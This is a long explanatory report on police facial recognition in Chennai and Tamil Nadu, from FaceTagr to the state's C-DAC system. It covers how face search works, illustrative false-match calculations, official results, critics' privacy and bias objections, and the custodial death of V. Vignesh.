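# Police facial recognition in Chennai and Tamil Nadu

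## The facial recognition systems police use in Tamil Nadu

Police in Tamil Nadu, the southern Indian state whose capital is Chennai, have used facial recognition since 2017 to check people's faces against photographs in criminal records. They began with FaceTagr, made by a private Chennai company of the same name. On 4 October 2021, the state launched its own system, the Face Recognition Software (FRS), for police across Tamil Nadu. The Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), a research body under the central government's technology ministry, built the FRS. The State Crime Records Bureau (SCRB), a unit of the Tamil Nadu Police, is responsible for it.

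Police say the software helps them identify wanted people, missing people and the dead. Critics, including the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, object that officers scan people they have no reason to suspect, compare them against flawed records, and do so without a specific law covering the practice. Much of the dispute depends on whose photographs the systems hold, whether an officer or a camera starts the search, and which of the many announced projects are running.

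### How a face search works

A phone that unlocks at the sight of its owner compares one face with one stored face. The police software does a one-to-many search, comparing one face with every face in a database. Sruthi Kalyani, a technology researcher at Jawaharlal Nehru University, outlines the process in Citizen Matters' *Can the Chennai police use facial recognition technology on you?*

The software first detects the face, then aligns it by turning and scaling the image so that the eyes, nose and mouth sit in standard positions. Next it converts the face into a list of numbers called a template. In modern systems a neural network does this, trained on many photographs to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for different people. The software compares the new template with the stored template of each photograph in the database and gives each pair a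 similarity score. It then returns a candidate list of the closest faces and their attached records. An officer has to judge whether any of them is the right person.

A match threshold is the lowest score that counts as a possible match. Delhi Police's smart glasses, for example, flag a person for closer scrutiny when similarity passes 60 percent, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Delhi Police to Deploy AI Smart Glasses With Facial Recognition*. With a higher threshold, the system wrongly flags fewer strangers but misses more wanted people whose old photographs are blurred or badly lit. The score is not a probability, so 60 percent similarity does not mean a six in ten chance that the two pictures show the same person.

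Searching a larger database also produces more false matches. If the software wrongly matches a face to any one stranger's photograph with probability *f*, and the database holds *N* photographs, a search for someone who is not in it will produce *N* × *f* false matches on average. With *f* at one in a million (a figure chosen only for illustration) and the 530,000 photographs that the state system searched at its launch, the average is 0.53, or about one false match for every two such searches. At the same error rate, a stranger trying to unlock someone's phone would succeed about once in a million attempts.

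In a phone search, an officer chooses a person, takes a picture and reads the result, and the person usually notices. Live camera matching compares every face the software can detect in a video feed with those of wanted people and others on a watchlist, so nobody has to be suspected first. It also makes far more comparisons. If 10,000 people pass a camera in an evening and the watchlist holds 67,000 faces, the software makes 670 million comparisons, and the same one-in-a-million error rate would produce about 670 false alerts. Live matching therefore needs a stricter threshold or a shorter watchlist, and in either case staff to weed out mistakes.

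### FaceTagr in Chennai and Madurai

FaceTagr's founders first meant it to find missing children, not criminals. Vijay Gnanadesikan, the chief executive, told Murali (2018), in *The Big Eye*, that the idea came from seeing children beg in Chennai traffic. He said a database of missing children's photographs already existed and software could search it. The company later looked for trafficking victims with Indian Railways and at about 24 checkpoints on the borders with Nepal and Bangladesh.

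Chennai police first used the product in October 2017 in T Nagar, a shopping district that attracts crowds and pickpockets before the Deepavali festival. They started with photographs of 12,000 people. By April 2018, according to figures from Gnanadesikan in The Federal's *Chennai police's use of facial recognition technology*, the database held photographs and other records of 67,000 people from Tamil Nadu and neighbouring Puducherry. That August, P. Aravindan, a deputy commissioner of police, told Murali that it had over 60,000 photographs, with more added daily.

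T Nagar had live camera matching from early on. Software compared faces in street video with the police database and showed likely matches to police staff, who checked them again before anyone acted. Gnanadesikan stressed that an alert was not evidence of a crime, since a person with a record might just be shopping. But it showed police where that person was. Aravindan valued the system mainly for identifying outsiders. Station crime teams knew their local offenders by sight, but a Chennai officer was unlikely to recognise a man from Tirunelveli, at the other end of the state.

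Officers also had a phone app that let them photograph someone on patrol, even at two in the morning, and learn in about a second whether he had a record. Previously, they had to take a suspect to the station and fingerprint him. Aravindan said officers had been told to photograph only people they found suspicious, and that the police had written an operating procedure to prevent misuse.

The extent of FaceTagr's use is less certain. An opinion piece in The Federal, hostile to the project, listed 250 cameras in T Nagar, coverage in 10 of Chennai's 12 police districts, more than 1,000 officers with the app, and use at two large festivals elsewhere in the state. It also reported that the crime records bureaus of four other southern states and Puducherry had supplied data. It gave no source for most of these numbers and did not show that all 250 cameras fed the matching software.

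Police in Madurai, in the south of the state, followed with a facial recognition app in September 2020. According to NDTV's *Madurai Police Launches Facial Recognition App To Reduce Crime Rate* (2020), they loaded it with photographs of people involved in murders, robberies and burglaries, and it showed a percentage score beside each match. Only officers with a one-time access code could install it, and they were ordered to use it mainly during night vehicle checks and where they had grounds for suspicion. But officers could search with a picture from the phone's gallery or a new photograph, so the person did not need to be present or know about the search. Madurai's commissioner was already talking to neighbouring districts about combining their records with the city's.

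### The state system

The 2021 launch replaced this city-by-city approach with one tool for the whole force. The Hindu reported that Chief Minister M.K. Stalin, who then headed the state government, inaugurated software that would compare suspects with more than 530,000 photographs. The photographs came from the Crime and Criminal Tracking Network and Systems (CCTNS), India's national police records network.

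C-DAC built the software on top of CCTNS, according to *India is Building Surveillance Infrastructure on Broken Data and Bad Policing* (2026) by Asvatha Babu, a Chennai researcher who wrote a doctoral dissertation on the system. CCTNS connects more than 15,000 police stations and holds their digitised records of complaints, investigations and court cases, along with photographs of suspects and convicts. Police assembled a collection of photographs specifically for FaceTagr, but the state system searches whatever stations file in their routine work, so a person can become searchable without anyone deciding to put them on a watch list. Babu found during fieldwork that this included people not yet involved in any case.

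Officers can run the software on a station computer or a phone. Within seconds of taking a picture, they see possible matches from the crime database. The matched records can show whether a warrant is pending and whether the person has a history sheet, the file that Indian police keep on people they regard as repeat offenders. Stations investigating the same person can share information. Police can also search with a photograph of a missing person or an unidentified body.

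Vinit Dev Wankhede, then head of the SCRB, told Citizen Matters that officers used the software on accused people and suspects, for police verification, and "selectively during night patrols". C. Sylendra Babu, then the state's police chief, added that it was linked to Kaval Udhavi, a Tamil Nadu Police phone app. Police say they do not store the pictures of people they scan this way, but outsiders cannot check this because police have not published the operating procedure.

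It is unclear how many people are in the database. The launch figure was 5.30 lakh photographs, while a 2024 press report gave more than 60 lakh records, over eleven times as many. The two figures probably measure different things. A police record can be an entry for a case or a person, with several photographs attached or none, so the gap does not prove that the number of searchable faces grew elevenfold in under three years. It is also unclear whether the 5.30 lakh photographs came from Tamil Nadu alone. If they came from all 15,000 stations nationwide, the average would be about 35 per station, which seems very low, so a state total looks more likely. However, Babu describes the photographs in CCTNS as coming from across the country.

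When the system launched, the government was still planning to match faces in CCTV footage to look for wanted and missing people at bus stands, railway stations, airports and festivals. Wankhede later said that only field officers used the software, and called the phone app less pervasive than cameras with built-in face recognition. By the police's account, the state system began as a phone and desktop search and was still one when Wankhede spoke, in 2022 or later.

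### What the street cameras do

Chennai has many cameras, but they do not necessarily all recognise faces. Under the Chennai Safe City Project, police planned 5,250 cameras at 1,750 places, with the feeds running to a central command centre. In the first phase, the centre was to show feeds from 4,008 cameras at 1,336 places. DT Next's *Safe City Project* lists software functions for detecting bag and phone snatching, harassment of women, abduction, vandalism, vehicle theft, tampering with cameras, and distress gestures, but does not list face matching.

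Chennai police asked suppliers for face recognition in December 2022, when they reissued a tender for a related programme, Mega City Policing. According to the technology news site MediaNama, which reviewed the terms, the police wanted a system that could search passport images, CCTNS, prison data or any other database available to them, and find "blacklisted" people in recorded video. They also wanted to add faces from newspapers, raids, sketches and pictures sent in by the public, and to give officers handheld devices that could send a face to a central server. The tender mentioned accuracy of over 70 percent, which is hard to interpret without knowing what the test would measure. An earlier tender, from 2021, was for drones, with face recognition as an optional extra.

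This tender shows what police wanted to buy, but not what they received or used. One earlier purchase never happened. The state had sanctioned Rs 85.25 lakh under a 2017-18 innovation scheme for face recognition at the Secretariat, the seat of government in Chennai, but the Government of Tamil Nadu's *G.O.(Ms.) No.94* (2021) cancelled it in February 2021. Project Panoptic, the Internet Freedom Foundation's public tracker of such projects, listed seven face recognition systems in the state when Citizen Matters consulted it, of which two were in use. One belonged to the police and the other to the state's e-governance agency, which used it to verify identity.

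Coimbatore, a large city in the west of the state, comes closer to a working example. In 2023 its police introduced cameras that compare faces with CCTNS and automatically alert the control room when they find a suspect. Officers had previously searched footage by hand. The system cost Rs 60 lakh, which the force raised by auctioning old vehicles. In DT Next's *Coimbatore city police introduce AI-based CCTV facial recognition systems*, an officer called it the first in Tamil Nadu, overlooking the one in T Nagar. The officer described the alerts in the future tense and did not say how many cameras there were.

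In 2025 Chennai police began work on a security network around Stalin's official residence. According to The News Minute's *Police launch AI-powered security network around CM Stalin's residence*, the plan included 100 cameras, 20 of them with face recognition, covering 29 roads and junctions and linked to the city's command centre. Anyone driving along Anna Salai, one of Chennai's main roads, could pass through the network. It was not yet fully operational at the time, and it is unconfirmed whether police finished it before Stalin left office the following year.

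The strongest evidence for live matching in Tamil Nadu is therefore still the T Nagar deployment of 2017 and 2018, which a serving officer described while it was running. The evidence for phone searches is much stronger and more recent.

### From CCTNS to NATGRID

The photographs and case records in CCTNS also feed into the National Intelligence Grid (NATGRID), a central government platform that lets agencies query many databases together. Babu says NATGRID's sources also include the Aadhaar national identity system, driving licences, passports, banks, telephone companies, airlines, railway bookings and road tolls. Another source is the National Population Register, which holds family details on 119 crore (1.19 billion) people.

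At first, only a few national agencies could use NATGRID. In July 2025 its chief executive, Piyush Goyal, wrote to state police forces urging them to use it "proactively". Babu reports that some Tamil Nadu officers have had access since that year. By December 2025 NATGRID was reportedly receiving 45,000 requests a month, but there is no breakdown by state.

Babu describes data flowing from CCTNS into NATGRID, which certain officers may consult about a person of interest in a crime. One police force can now have both face search and access to NATGRID, so an officer could learn a name from a roadside face search and a colleague could use it to start a much wider inquiry. Babu does not claim that a constable's face search itself opens someone's bank records, and the arrangement described does not amount to that.

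### The position in late 2026

The state system was still in use in July 2026, when Babu described officers on night patrol pointing phones at pedestrians and two-wheeler riders. Chennai police have probably stopped using FaceTagr. Citizen Matters wrote that police used the FaceTagr app "earlier" and described C-DAC's software as the current system, and Babu's 2026 account of police practice does not mention the company. But neither Chennai nor Madurai police appear to have announced an end to its use, and it is less clear whether Madurai police have stopped.

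Tamil Nadu's government changed on 10 May 2026, when C. Joseph Vijay, founder of the party Tamilaga Vettri Kazhagam, became Chief Minister (News On AIR, *TVK founder C. Joseph Vijay takes oath as Tamil Nadu Chief Minister*, 2026). His first policing decisions created a women's safety task force and an anti-drug task force, according to Asianet Newsable. The revised budget of 5 August gave the home department Rs 17,290 crore, and DT Next highlighted its police measures on housing, women's safety and narcotics. The new government also has a minister for artificial intelligence, Dr. Kumar R., whose technology programme for 2026-27 centres on digital governance, cybersecurity, connectivity and jobs, Deccan Chronicle reported. Police facial recognition is not among these headline items, though the budget could still include a smaller purchase. There is no sign so far that the new government has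 expanded or reconsidered the system.

The regional press has reported on several newer police technologies, but none is shown to match faces in Tamil Nadu. In August 2026 Chengalpattu district, just south of Chennai, launched a drone programme called Vaanvizhi. Tamil Murasu's *‘வான்விழி’ திட்டம் தொடக்கம்* (2026) describes drones that watch crowds and isolated places, look for smuggling and illegal liquor, and help direct patrol cars through the 112 emergency line, with other districts to follow. Armed police who guard prisoners are getting cameras on their uniforms, which K. Vasudevan (2026), in the Tamil daily *Dinamani*, presents as a way to monitor the prisoners. Either kind of camera could supply images for a separate face search later.

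The documented deployment of smart glasses is in Delhi, not Tamil Nadu. In July, Kava and Karunakaran wrote in *Explained* about Delhi Police's use of the glasses at protests. The Tamil daily *Dinamalar* ran a piece in August 2026 about glasses that pick criminals out of a crowd, but filed it under national news.

In a September 2026 case, Chennai police used AI to help trace a murder suspect who had been on the run for 19 years, according to the Kannada newspaper *Udayavani*. They used age progression, which alters an old photograph to suggest how the person might look now. Unlike facial recognition, age progression doesn't search for a match. Investigators could run the altered picture through the state's facial recognition system afterwards, but it is not known whether they did so in this case.

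## The police case and the evidence on whether it works

Officers defend face search mainly by arguing, as Aravindan did about T Nagar, that a patrol is unlikely to recognise an offender from another part of the state. Wankhede, then head of the SCRB, argued that searching the records by name is a poor substitute. "Name-based search gives extremely large number of matches," he said in The Hindu's 2022 article *Face recognition app helps detect fugitives*. A face search can also find someone who has changed his name.

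The article describes two successes. In one, two constables checking vehicles early on a Sunday stopped a man on a two-wheeler with a boy riding behind him. The man said he was only giving the boy a lift. When the boy answered evasively, the constables photographed him, and the app matched him to a boy who had run away from a home where he had been placed because of theft cases. Another station had already registered him as missing, and the constables' colleagues handed him over to that station.

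In the other case, police in the hill district of Nilgiris had listed a burglar called Ravi, alias Peter, as absconding since 2002 and were thinking of closing his history sheet. When they searched with his photograph, they found the same face under another name in a record from Kottar, near the southern tip of the state, which listed six house burglaries and a pending warrant. A name search would not have connected the two records. The article does not mention an arrest.

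In Ravi's case, police used an existing picture of a wanted man and did not need to stop anyone. The boy's case began with a street check, but the constables had reason to wonder about him before they took out the phone. Neither case supports photographing people who have given no cause for suspicion.

The search takes seconds, and the software was cheap to develop. Senior officers said at the launch that a patrol could use the results to decide whether to arrest someone and could alert the station that wanted him, according to DT Next's *Facial recognition software launched to find repeat offenders*. Wankhede said development had a one-time cost of Rs 38 lakh, whereas commercial suppliers charge for every user. With 40,000 personnel using the app in 2022, that comes to Rs 95 per user.

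Sylendra Babu, the police chief at the time, also cited finding missing people and identifying bodies as uses for the technology. Few critics would object to these uses, and identifying a body does not require scanning passers-by.

Wankhede is right that phone searches intrude less than face-matching cameras, but the point is weaker because police have adopted both. At the launch of the phone app, Sylendra Babu was already describing plans for video software that would also analyse large protests, and Coimbatore's police have since introduced face-matching CCTV.

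### What the official figures count

The most detailed official results appear in the Government of Tamil Nadu's *Policy Note 2023-2024* (2023), which sets out the work of the police for the state legislature. From 4 October 2021, officers using the software found a criminal history for these people:

| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Police verification applicants | 722 |
| Passport applicants | 336 |
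| Suspects | 132 |
| Accused | 3,891 |
| Total | 5,081 |

The note gives no end date for this count. Neighbouring figures run to 31 December 2022. If the face search count does too, it covers 454 days and averages about 11 people a day. If it runs to the end of March 2023, the average is about nine.

Wankhede told Citizen Matters that the software produced 10 to 100 matches a day. Over 454 days that would be 4,540 to 45,400 matches, so the official total is near the bottom of his range. He may have been counting possible matches before officers checked them, or describing a busier period.

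More than three quarters of the 5,081 were accused people, a term Indian police normally use for someone already named in a case. For most of them, the search probably added to what police knew about someone they had already identified. The 132 suspects seem to fit the night-patrol argument best, at about two a week statewide. But the note does not define its categories, and officers may have recorded some people stopped on patrol as accused after finding a warrant.

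The pattern was similar in 2022, when The Hindu reported on the app. Police had by then found criminal cases against 76 suspects, 473 accused people and 359 people undergoing passport and other checks. By the time of the policy note, the number of accused had grown eightfold, while the number of suspects had not doubled.

These figures don't measure how well the search works, because the note omits the number of searches. The 5,081 people could have been found in 10,000 searches, which would be impressive, or in five million, which would mean that officers had photographed about a thousand people for every one with a record. The note also omits false matches and any arrests or convictions that depended on a match. People with a "criminal history" are not necessarily wanted, and someone with an old case may be free to go.

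The police have published this kind of information for fingerprint work. According to the same note, fingerprint staff visited about 5,536 crime scenes in 2022 and identified criminals in 698 cases, or roughly one in eight. A comparable figure for face search would need only a count of searches, which the software could presumably log.

The value of face search for screening applicants depends on how many people it catches that an ordinary records check misses. By the end of 2022, police had used the CCTNS portal and mobile app to find criminal cases against 16,235 passport applicants and 27,183 police verification applicants. Those totals are much larger than the 336 and 722 from face search, but they cover a longer period, and the two sets may overlap. Face search added something valuable if most of the 1,058 applicants it identified had changed their names, but little if a search by name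 would have found the same cases.

There is even less evidence for the claim about missing people. The note credits CCTNS data with matching 1,125 missing people to unidentified bodies and tracing another 70 alive, but it does not attribute any of these to face search. Officers can also match such records by description, date or place. The case of the runaway boy shows that face search can find a missing person, but there is no official count of such cases.

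These results are now more than three years old. The government issues a policy note with each year's budget, so newer totals may exist.

Wankhede said that face search prevents crime, but the evidence offered for such claims is usually about larger packages of technology. Hyderabad's police commissioner, C.V. Anand, said that jewellery muggings there fell from 1,033 a year to fewer than 50 after police deployed cameras and other tools, according to Jain (2022), in *Police in India are using facial recognition software to enforce COVID restrictions*. These figures cannot show how much face search contributed to the fall. Takshashila Institution's *AI Based Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) repeats a claim that smart technologies "could" cut crime by 30 to 40 percent, but this is a possible effect, not a result from Tamil Nadu.

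### How often a search could find the wrong person

Police have not released a count of false matches, so the best available substitute is a calculation. At an illustrative rate of one false match per million comparisons, a search for someone not on file would return an average of 0.53 false matches, with some searches returning none and others two or three. This rate is not a measurement of C-DAC's software.

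To find how many searches go wrong at all, start with the chance that one comparison does not produce a false match, which is 1 − *f*. The chance that all *N* comparisons avoid one is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *N* times, assuming that the errors are independent. The chance of at least one false match is therefore:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N* = 1 − 0.999999^530,000 ≈ 0.41

So about 41 percent of searches of people with no record would return somebody else's.

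Larger databases make this worse. Police in the southern state of Telangana now search 9.8 lakh photographs in 15 seconds, according to the Telugu news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026). The last row below assumes one searchable photograph for each of the 60 lakh records reported for Tamil Nadu in 2024, which probably overstates the number of photographs.

| Photographs searched | Average false matches | Searches with at least one |
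|---|---|---|
| 530,000 (Tamil Nadu at launch) | 0.53 | 41% |
| 980,000 (Telangana, 2026) | 0.98 | 62% |
| 6,000,000 (Tamil Nadu, upper case) | 6 | 99.8% |

The share of matches that are wrong also depends on how many of the people stopped have records. Suppose officers search 1,000 people, of whom 20 have records, and the software finds all 20. At the 41 percent rate, it would also return a false match for about 400 of the other 980, so about 19 in every 20 matches would be wrong. That share would be lower if officers stopped people only for good reason, because more of those stopped would have records.

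### What independent tests show

The best commercial software does far better than the illustration. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an ongoing test of one-to-many search and publishes two error rates. The false negative rate is the share of searches that miss a person who is in the database. The false positive rate, which is the kind of rate the 41 percent above represents, is the share of searches for an absent person that return at least one wrong match.

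In July 2024, software from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15 percent of people at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). At those rates, the 1,000 people in the example would produce about 20 correct matches and one false one. To produce only one false match when comparing each person with 530,000 photographs, software would need a false match rate of about one in 530 million comparisons.

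Accuracy has improved since then. In August 2026 the biometrics supplier IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in most of the NIST scenarios, including searches of police photographs of 12 million people. It also said that its errors in a test with visa and border photographs had fallen by more than 40 percent since its 2025 entry. A database the size of Tamil Nadu's therefore need not overwhelm officers with mistakes.

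But those results are for NEC's and IDEMIA's software, and Tamil Nadu uses C-DAC's. The policy note gives no error rate for it, and Wankhede gave none when he made his case to The Hindu and Citizen Matters. Without an error rate, we can't tell whether a patrol's results are closer to the 20 correct matches and one false one or to the 20 correct and 400 false.

Faces are also harder to match on the street. NITI Aayog, the central government's policy think tank, lists expression, pose and lighting among the causes of error, and warns of bias by sex and race. A phone picture of a rider at midnight is hard to match to a station photograph, particularly one taken decades earlier, as Ravi's may have been. A convincing test for Tamil Nadu would run C-DAC's software on pictures like these of Indian faces, and report errors separately for men and women and for different skin tones.

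### What an officer's check can correct

The design of the candidate list may matter as much as the software's accuracy. Senior officers told DT Next in 2021 that a search would show photographs of 20 people who closely resembled the person stopped. That suggests the list has a fixed length, with no match threshold to exclude weak matches. If so, every search of a person with no record returns photographs of 20 other people, and the 41 percent figure makes the system look better than it is.

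NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) treats a search with no threshold as "investigation" and one with a threshold as "identification". For investigation, sometimes called lead generation, NIST measures how often the right person appears near the top of the list. This kind of search suits a detective who has time to examine 20 faces and rule most of them out, but it suits a constable at a roadside check much less, because the software returns a list of faces even when the person is not in the database.

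In a demonstration in Hyderabad in January 2022, an official scanned a woman reporter's face with the local police app, which within seconds returned a list of five possible matches from the state's criminal database. Jain reported that three were men, so at least three of the matches were wrong. Criminal databases contain far more men than women, which leaves fewer women's faces to fill such a list. One search of another state's software, almost five years ago, cannot establish an error rate for Tamil Nadu.

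Any officer would have dismissed those three at a glance. Officers can also rule out matches of the wrong age or build, compare the remaining records with an identity card, and ask questions. The two women on the Hyderabad list would have been harder to rule out. The software picks the most similar faces from hundreds of thousands, so the wrong matches left after a first look tend to be people who resemble the person stopped. Questioning may not settle it, since a fugitive living under a new name and an innocent lookalike would both deny being the person in the record.

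Fingerprints could settle many of these cases, but would require the trip to the station that the app is supposed to save. They would not settle all of them, because Tamil Nadu's fingerprint bureau held the prints of 204,839 convicted people at the time of the policy note, fewer than 40 percent of the number of faces on file at the launch.

An officer checking the app's results by eye cannot catch every error. If the software misses a wanted man, the constable has no correct match to confirm and lets him go. Even when the face match is correct, the record attached to it may contain a mistake. Officers may also ignore a search that finds nothing. In interviews with Babu, some Tamil Nadu officers admitted detaining people for questioning on "instinct" despite a clear negative result from the app.

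## The critics' case and the evidence of harm

On 7 December 2022, police stopped a Chennai commuter named Siddharth near the Thillai Ganga Nagar subway, photographed his face and let him go. They did not answer when he asked why. He complained on Twitter the next day, and the Greater Chennai Police replied that they used face recognition at night "to verify the persons moving around", that it helped them identify criminals instantly, and that there was "nothing to worry", according to The News Minute (2022).

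Other people had similar stories. A food delivery worker told Citizen Matters that officers stopped his scooter after midnight, took his picture and ignored him when he pointed out he had his licence and was wearing a helmet. Praveen, who lives in the suburb of Thoraipakkam, said he could not tell whether the officer had used the app or saved his photograph in the phone's gallery.

Police had described the searches as selective, but the only reason they gave in their reply to Siddharth was that people were out at night. The officers may have had reasons for suspicion that they did not disclose.

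Project Panoptic objected that this "casts a presumption of criminality on the entire population". It also said the practice violated the right to privacy and the Supreme Court's judgment on the Aadhaar identity system. Two members of parliament from parties allied with Stalin's then wrote letters.

D. Ravikumar, the MP for Villupuram, wrote to Stalin on 10 December. According to The News Minute's *TN MP expresses concern over face recognition of citizens by cops*, he argued that no state or national law allowed the practice, and that nobody can freely consent when a police officer asks. He also suspected that officers were biased in choosing whom to stop. People had no way of knowing why police wanted the pictures, who else would get them or when police would delete them. Ravikumar wanted the searches halted until there was a law, and an independent body to monitor the technology. Karti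 Chidambaram, the MP for Sivaganga, made a narrower argument to the city's police commissioner, writing that without a law and safeguards, "the use of such systems is illegal" (Madras Musings, 2023).

Wankhede replied that the criminal identification law allowed police to photograph people, and called the software "a prevention and detection tool rather than a prosecution tool". He also promised Citizen Matters that officers would tell people orally about the face search. It is not known whether patrols began doing so. Telling people would have answered the delivery worker's question but not Ravikumar's point about consent, since they would still have had little choice. Babu said she did not see how anyone could legally refuse.

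Police say they do not keep the pictures they take this way, but Srikanth L, a technologist who works on public interest issues, pointed out that they had not disclosed whether the software logs every picture in a separate database of suspects. The News Minute's article on Ravikumar's letter said that police were adding pictures of people out at night to the database, but the police tweet doesn't say this. Even if the app deletes every unmatched picture, an officer could photograph someone with the phone's ordinary camera, as Praveen feared. If a search finds a match and police then accuse the person of an offence, they can keep the photograph for up to 75 years, according to Citizen Matters.

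In December 2022 The News Minute reported that the database held 6 lakh photographs from across the state, up from 5.3 lakh at the launch. Madras Musings gave a figure of 6.6 lakh a few weeks later. The News Minute's wording makes it more likely that the launch figure was also a state total. Routine filing by police stations could explain an increase of this size, so the growth is not evidence that police were storing pictures of passers-by.

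### The demand for a ban

The state could meet Chidambaram's objection by passing a law with safeguards, but the Internet Freedom Foundation wants more. In November 2021, Project Panoptic (2021) called for a complete ban on facial recognition by government bodies, police and security agencies while launching a campaign in Hyderabad with the international rights groups Amnesty International and Article 19. Amnesty's own demand also covered private companies, including those that make, sell or export the technology for mass surveillance.

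Anushka Jain, a lawyer at the foundation, told The News Minute that no facial recognition system is fully accurate, and that it is too late to correct a mistake after police have harassed an innocent person. This argument is too broad on its own, because witnesses and fingerprint examiners make mistakes too. A better argument for a ban is that police can easily change what they use the software for. Even if a rule limits searches to suspects, officers can use the same phone and database to search anyone's face, and outsiders can't see which searches they make. But a complete ban would also stop police from using face searches to identify dead bodies, a use to which the critics' objections hardly apply.

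Project Panoptic mainly works to find out what systems exist. Volunteers from two technology groups, DataKind and Frappe, helped build its public tracker, according to Project Panoptic's *About the Project*. The foundation also requests government records under the Right to Information (RTI) Act, 2005. In *RTI to Puducherry Police on Facetagr*, it asked which law authorised the technology, whether police had sought a legal opinion or assessed the effect on privacy before buying it, and what rules governed its use.

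Puducherry is a separate territory with its own police. The foundation sent another request to a government school in Triplicane, a Chennai neighbourhood, with 15 questions about the school's face recognition system, including where the cameras were, what they cost, who could see the footage and how long the school kept it. Project Panoptic's *RTI to Tamil Nadu e-Governance Agency and School Education Department* still lists the request as "Filed", with no reply. It is unclear if the foundation sent the Tamil Nadu Police a similar request. No reply from the force seems to be public, so the foundation's case against it depends on press reports, tenders and officers' statements.

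The tracker listed seven systems in Tamil Nadu in late 2022, two of them in use, but those figures are now out of date. Biometric Update's *Indian police use of facial recognition in Chennai may violate privacy* gave the tracker's national total as 126 in December 2022. SFLC.in's *Deployment of Facial Recognition Technology for State Surveillance and Monitoring* gave the same number for June 2023, which may mean nobody had updated the list. Coimbatore's police introduced their face-matching cameras in 2023, so at least three systems are probably in use in the state if the two earlier ones are still running. The planned network around the chief minister's residence would make four. There seems to be no newer published count for the state.

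### Whose faces are in the records

Babu's research gives the closest view of how photographs get into the database, though it did not measure error rates. For her doctorate at American University in Washington, she interviewed police officers and spent time with the data entry operators who type station records into CCTNS. According to Tech Policy Press' *Asvatha Babu*, her dissertation was about the "cultural construction" of facial recognition, roughly how people come to see it as useful and normal.

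She also looked for critics of the technology from early on. In a post on the Internet Freedom Foundation's forum, *Local orgs/activist groups in Chennai working on surveillance/privacy?*, she asked for groups resisting police use of facial recognition or teaching the public about it, as well as any training police. Her 2026 essay doesn't say how many officers she interviewed or how many stations she visited. Her findings are good evidence that certain practices exist, but not of how common they are.

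The database includes people with no case against them. The operators told her this was because they had instructions to collect photographs of any "bad characters" and "suspects". This undercuts the usual official description of the database as a collection of criminals. A patrol can get a correct match for someone the police have never accused of anything.

Babu also found mistakes in the text attached to the photographs. The software that converted Tamil names into English letters often got them wrong. Tamil script uses the same letter for the sounds *p* and *b*, for example, so one name can have two English spellings. This partly supports Wankhede, who argued that searching by name works badly. A face search can find a record under a misspelt name, but the officer then has to rely on the rest of the record.

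The operators had so much paperwork that they rushed, and left fields empty when they thought the information was irrelevant. Babu does not say which fields. A missing middle name would do little harm, but if an operator leaves out the outcome of a case, a constable may treat someone whom a court has acquitted as if the case were still open.

Babu's larger argument is that when an officer searches a face against biased crime records, the software presents the force's old suspicions as new evidence. Police in India have long watched certain communities more closely, including Muslims, tribal communities and Dalits (the castes once treated as "untouchable"), so these groups are over-represented in the records. In many states, police standing orders also allow officers to watch whole families because of their association with "habitual offenders".

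A made-up example shows how this could happen even if the software never mismatched a face. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 10,000 residents, 500 of whom have committed an offence. Police have watched the first closely and hold records on 300 of its offenders, but on only 100 in the second. If patrols scan 1,000 residents in each, they will get about 30 matches in the first neighbourhood and 10 in the second, although they will have met about 50 offenders in each. If police have also photographed 200 innocent residents of the first neighbourhood as "suspects", matches there rise to about 50. A commander who plans patrols by counting matches would then send more officers to the first neighbourhood, and they would add more people to the records.

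We don't know how strong this effect is in Tamil Nadu. Babu's essay doesn't break down the state's photographs by caste or religion, and police do not appear to have published a breakdown. The bias in whom police watch is older than the software, but the software spreads its effects, because a photograph that one station took on a hunch can now come up at a roadside stop anywhere in the state.

A face search could also protect people from biased policing, but only if officers accept the result. An officer who distrusts a young man because of where he lives could scan him, find no match and let him go. But the officers who told Babu that they acted on "instinct" did not accept the result.

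There are also no clear limits on whom an officer may scan. The system has no formal criteria for deciding who is a suspect, according to Biometric Update's *Indian police adopt facial recognition despite risk of massive data breaches*. Marda (2020) had already noted that police in Chennai were using the technology to pick out "suspicious looking people" in crowded places. Matching software can't judge whether someone looks suspicious, so officers make that decision.

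### The death of V. Vignesh

The most serious harm that critics link to a face search is the death of V. Vignesh, a 25-year-old Dalit man who gave horse rides on Chennai's Marina beach. Police stopped him and his friend Suresh in an autorickshaw on the night of 18 April 2022, and he died the next day. According to Babu, a quick face search at a routine traffic stop revealed a minor pending case against Vignesh, which "somehow led to a police chase" and then to his torture and death in custody.

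The autorickshaw driver, G. Prabhu, gave a different account in DT Next's *Vignesh beaten up for about 3 hours*. He said police stopped them near Kelley's traffic signal, where Suresh gave his name as Ramesh. Officers scanned Suresh's face, found his real name and the cases pending against him, and began to beat him. Vignesh begged them to stop because Suresh was drunk. The officers then noticed Vignesh's knife, which he said he used on his horses' hooves. They did not believe him and beat him with wooden logs until 2 am.

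Prabhu's account of whose face the officers scanned is more likely to be right than Babu's. Prabhu was there and gave his account soon after the death, whereas Babu was writing four years later and mentions the case only briefly. By his own account, Prabhu falsely told the police that he didn't know Suresh, but he had no obvious reason to misreport whose face they scanned.

If he is right, the search worked as police say it should, by finding the record of a man who had given a false name, and the violence followed a correct match. Vignesh drew the officers' attention because of his plea for his friend and then the knife, not because of a search of his own face. The search may still have contributed to the violence, since Prabhu says the beating of Suresh began after it. Nobody can say whether the officers would have beaten either man without the search.

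Police in Tamil Nadu have killed people in custody without using facial recognition. In April 2026 a Madurai court sentenced nine officers to death for torturing and killing P. Jayaraj and P. Bennix, according to Amnesty International's *India* (2026). The killings took place in 2020, the year before the state's facial recognition system began.

Police first said that Vignesh had a seizure and died on the way to hospital. The post-mortem found 13 external injuries, including a broken shin bone, according to *Vignesh* by People's Watch, a rights group that helped the family. The group says that officers beat the two men for more than three hours with a police helmet and pieces of wood from a building site, and that police threatened the family and forced them to take Rs 1 lakh. Its detailed account of the night doesn't mention a face search.

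The state's Crime Branch CID, which took over the investigation, arrested six men that May, one of them a member of the Home Guard, a volunteer auxiliary force. They got bail in August because investigators had not filed charges within 90 days. On 31 October the Madras High Court rejected a request by Vignesh's brother to move the case to the national Central Bureau of Investigation, because the judge found the state's investigation satisfactory.

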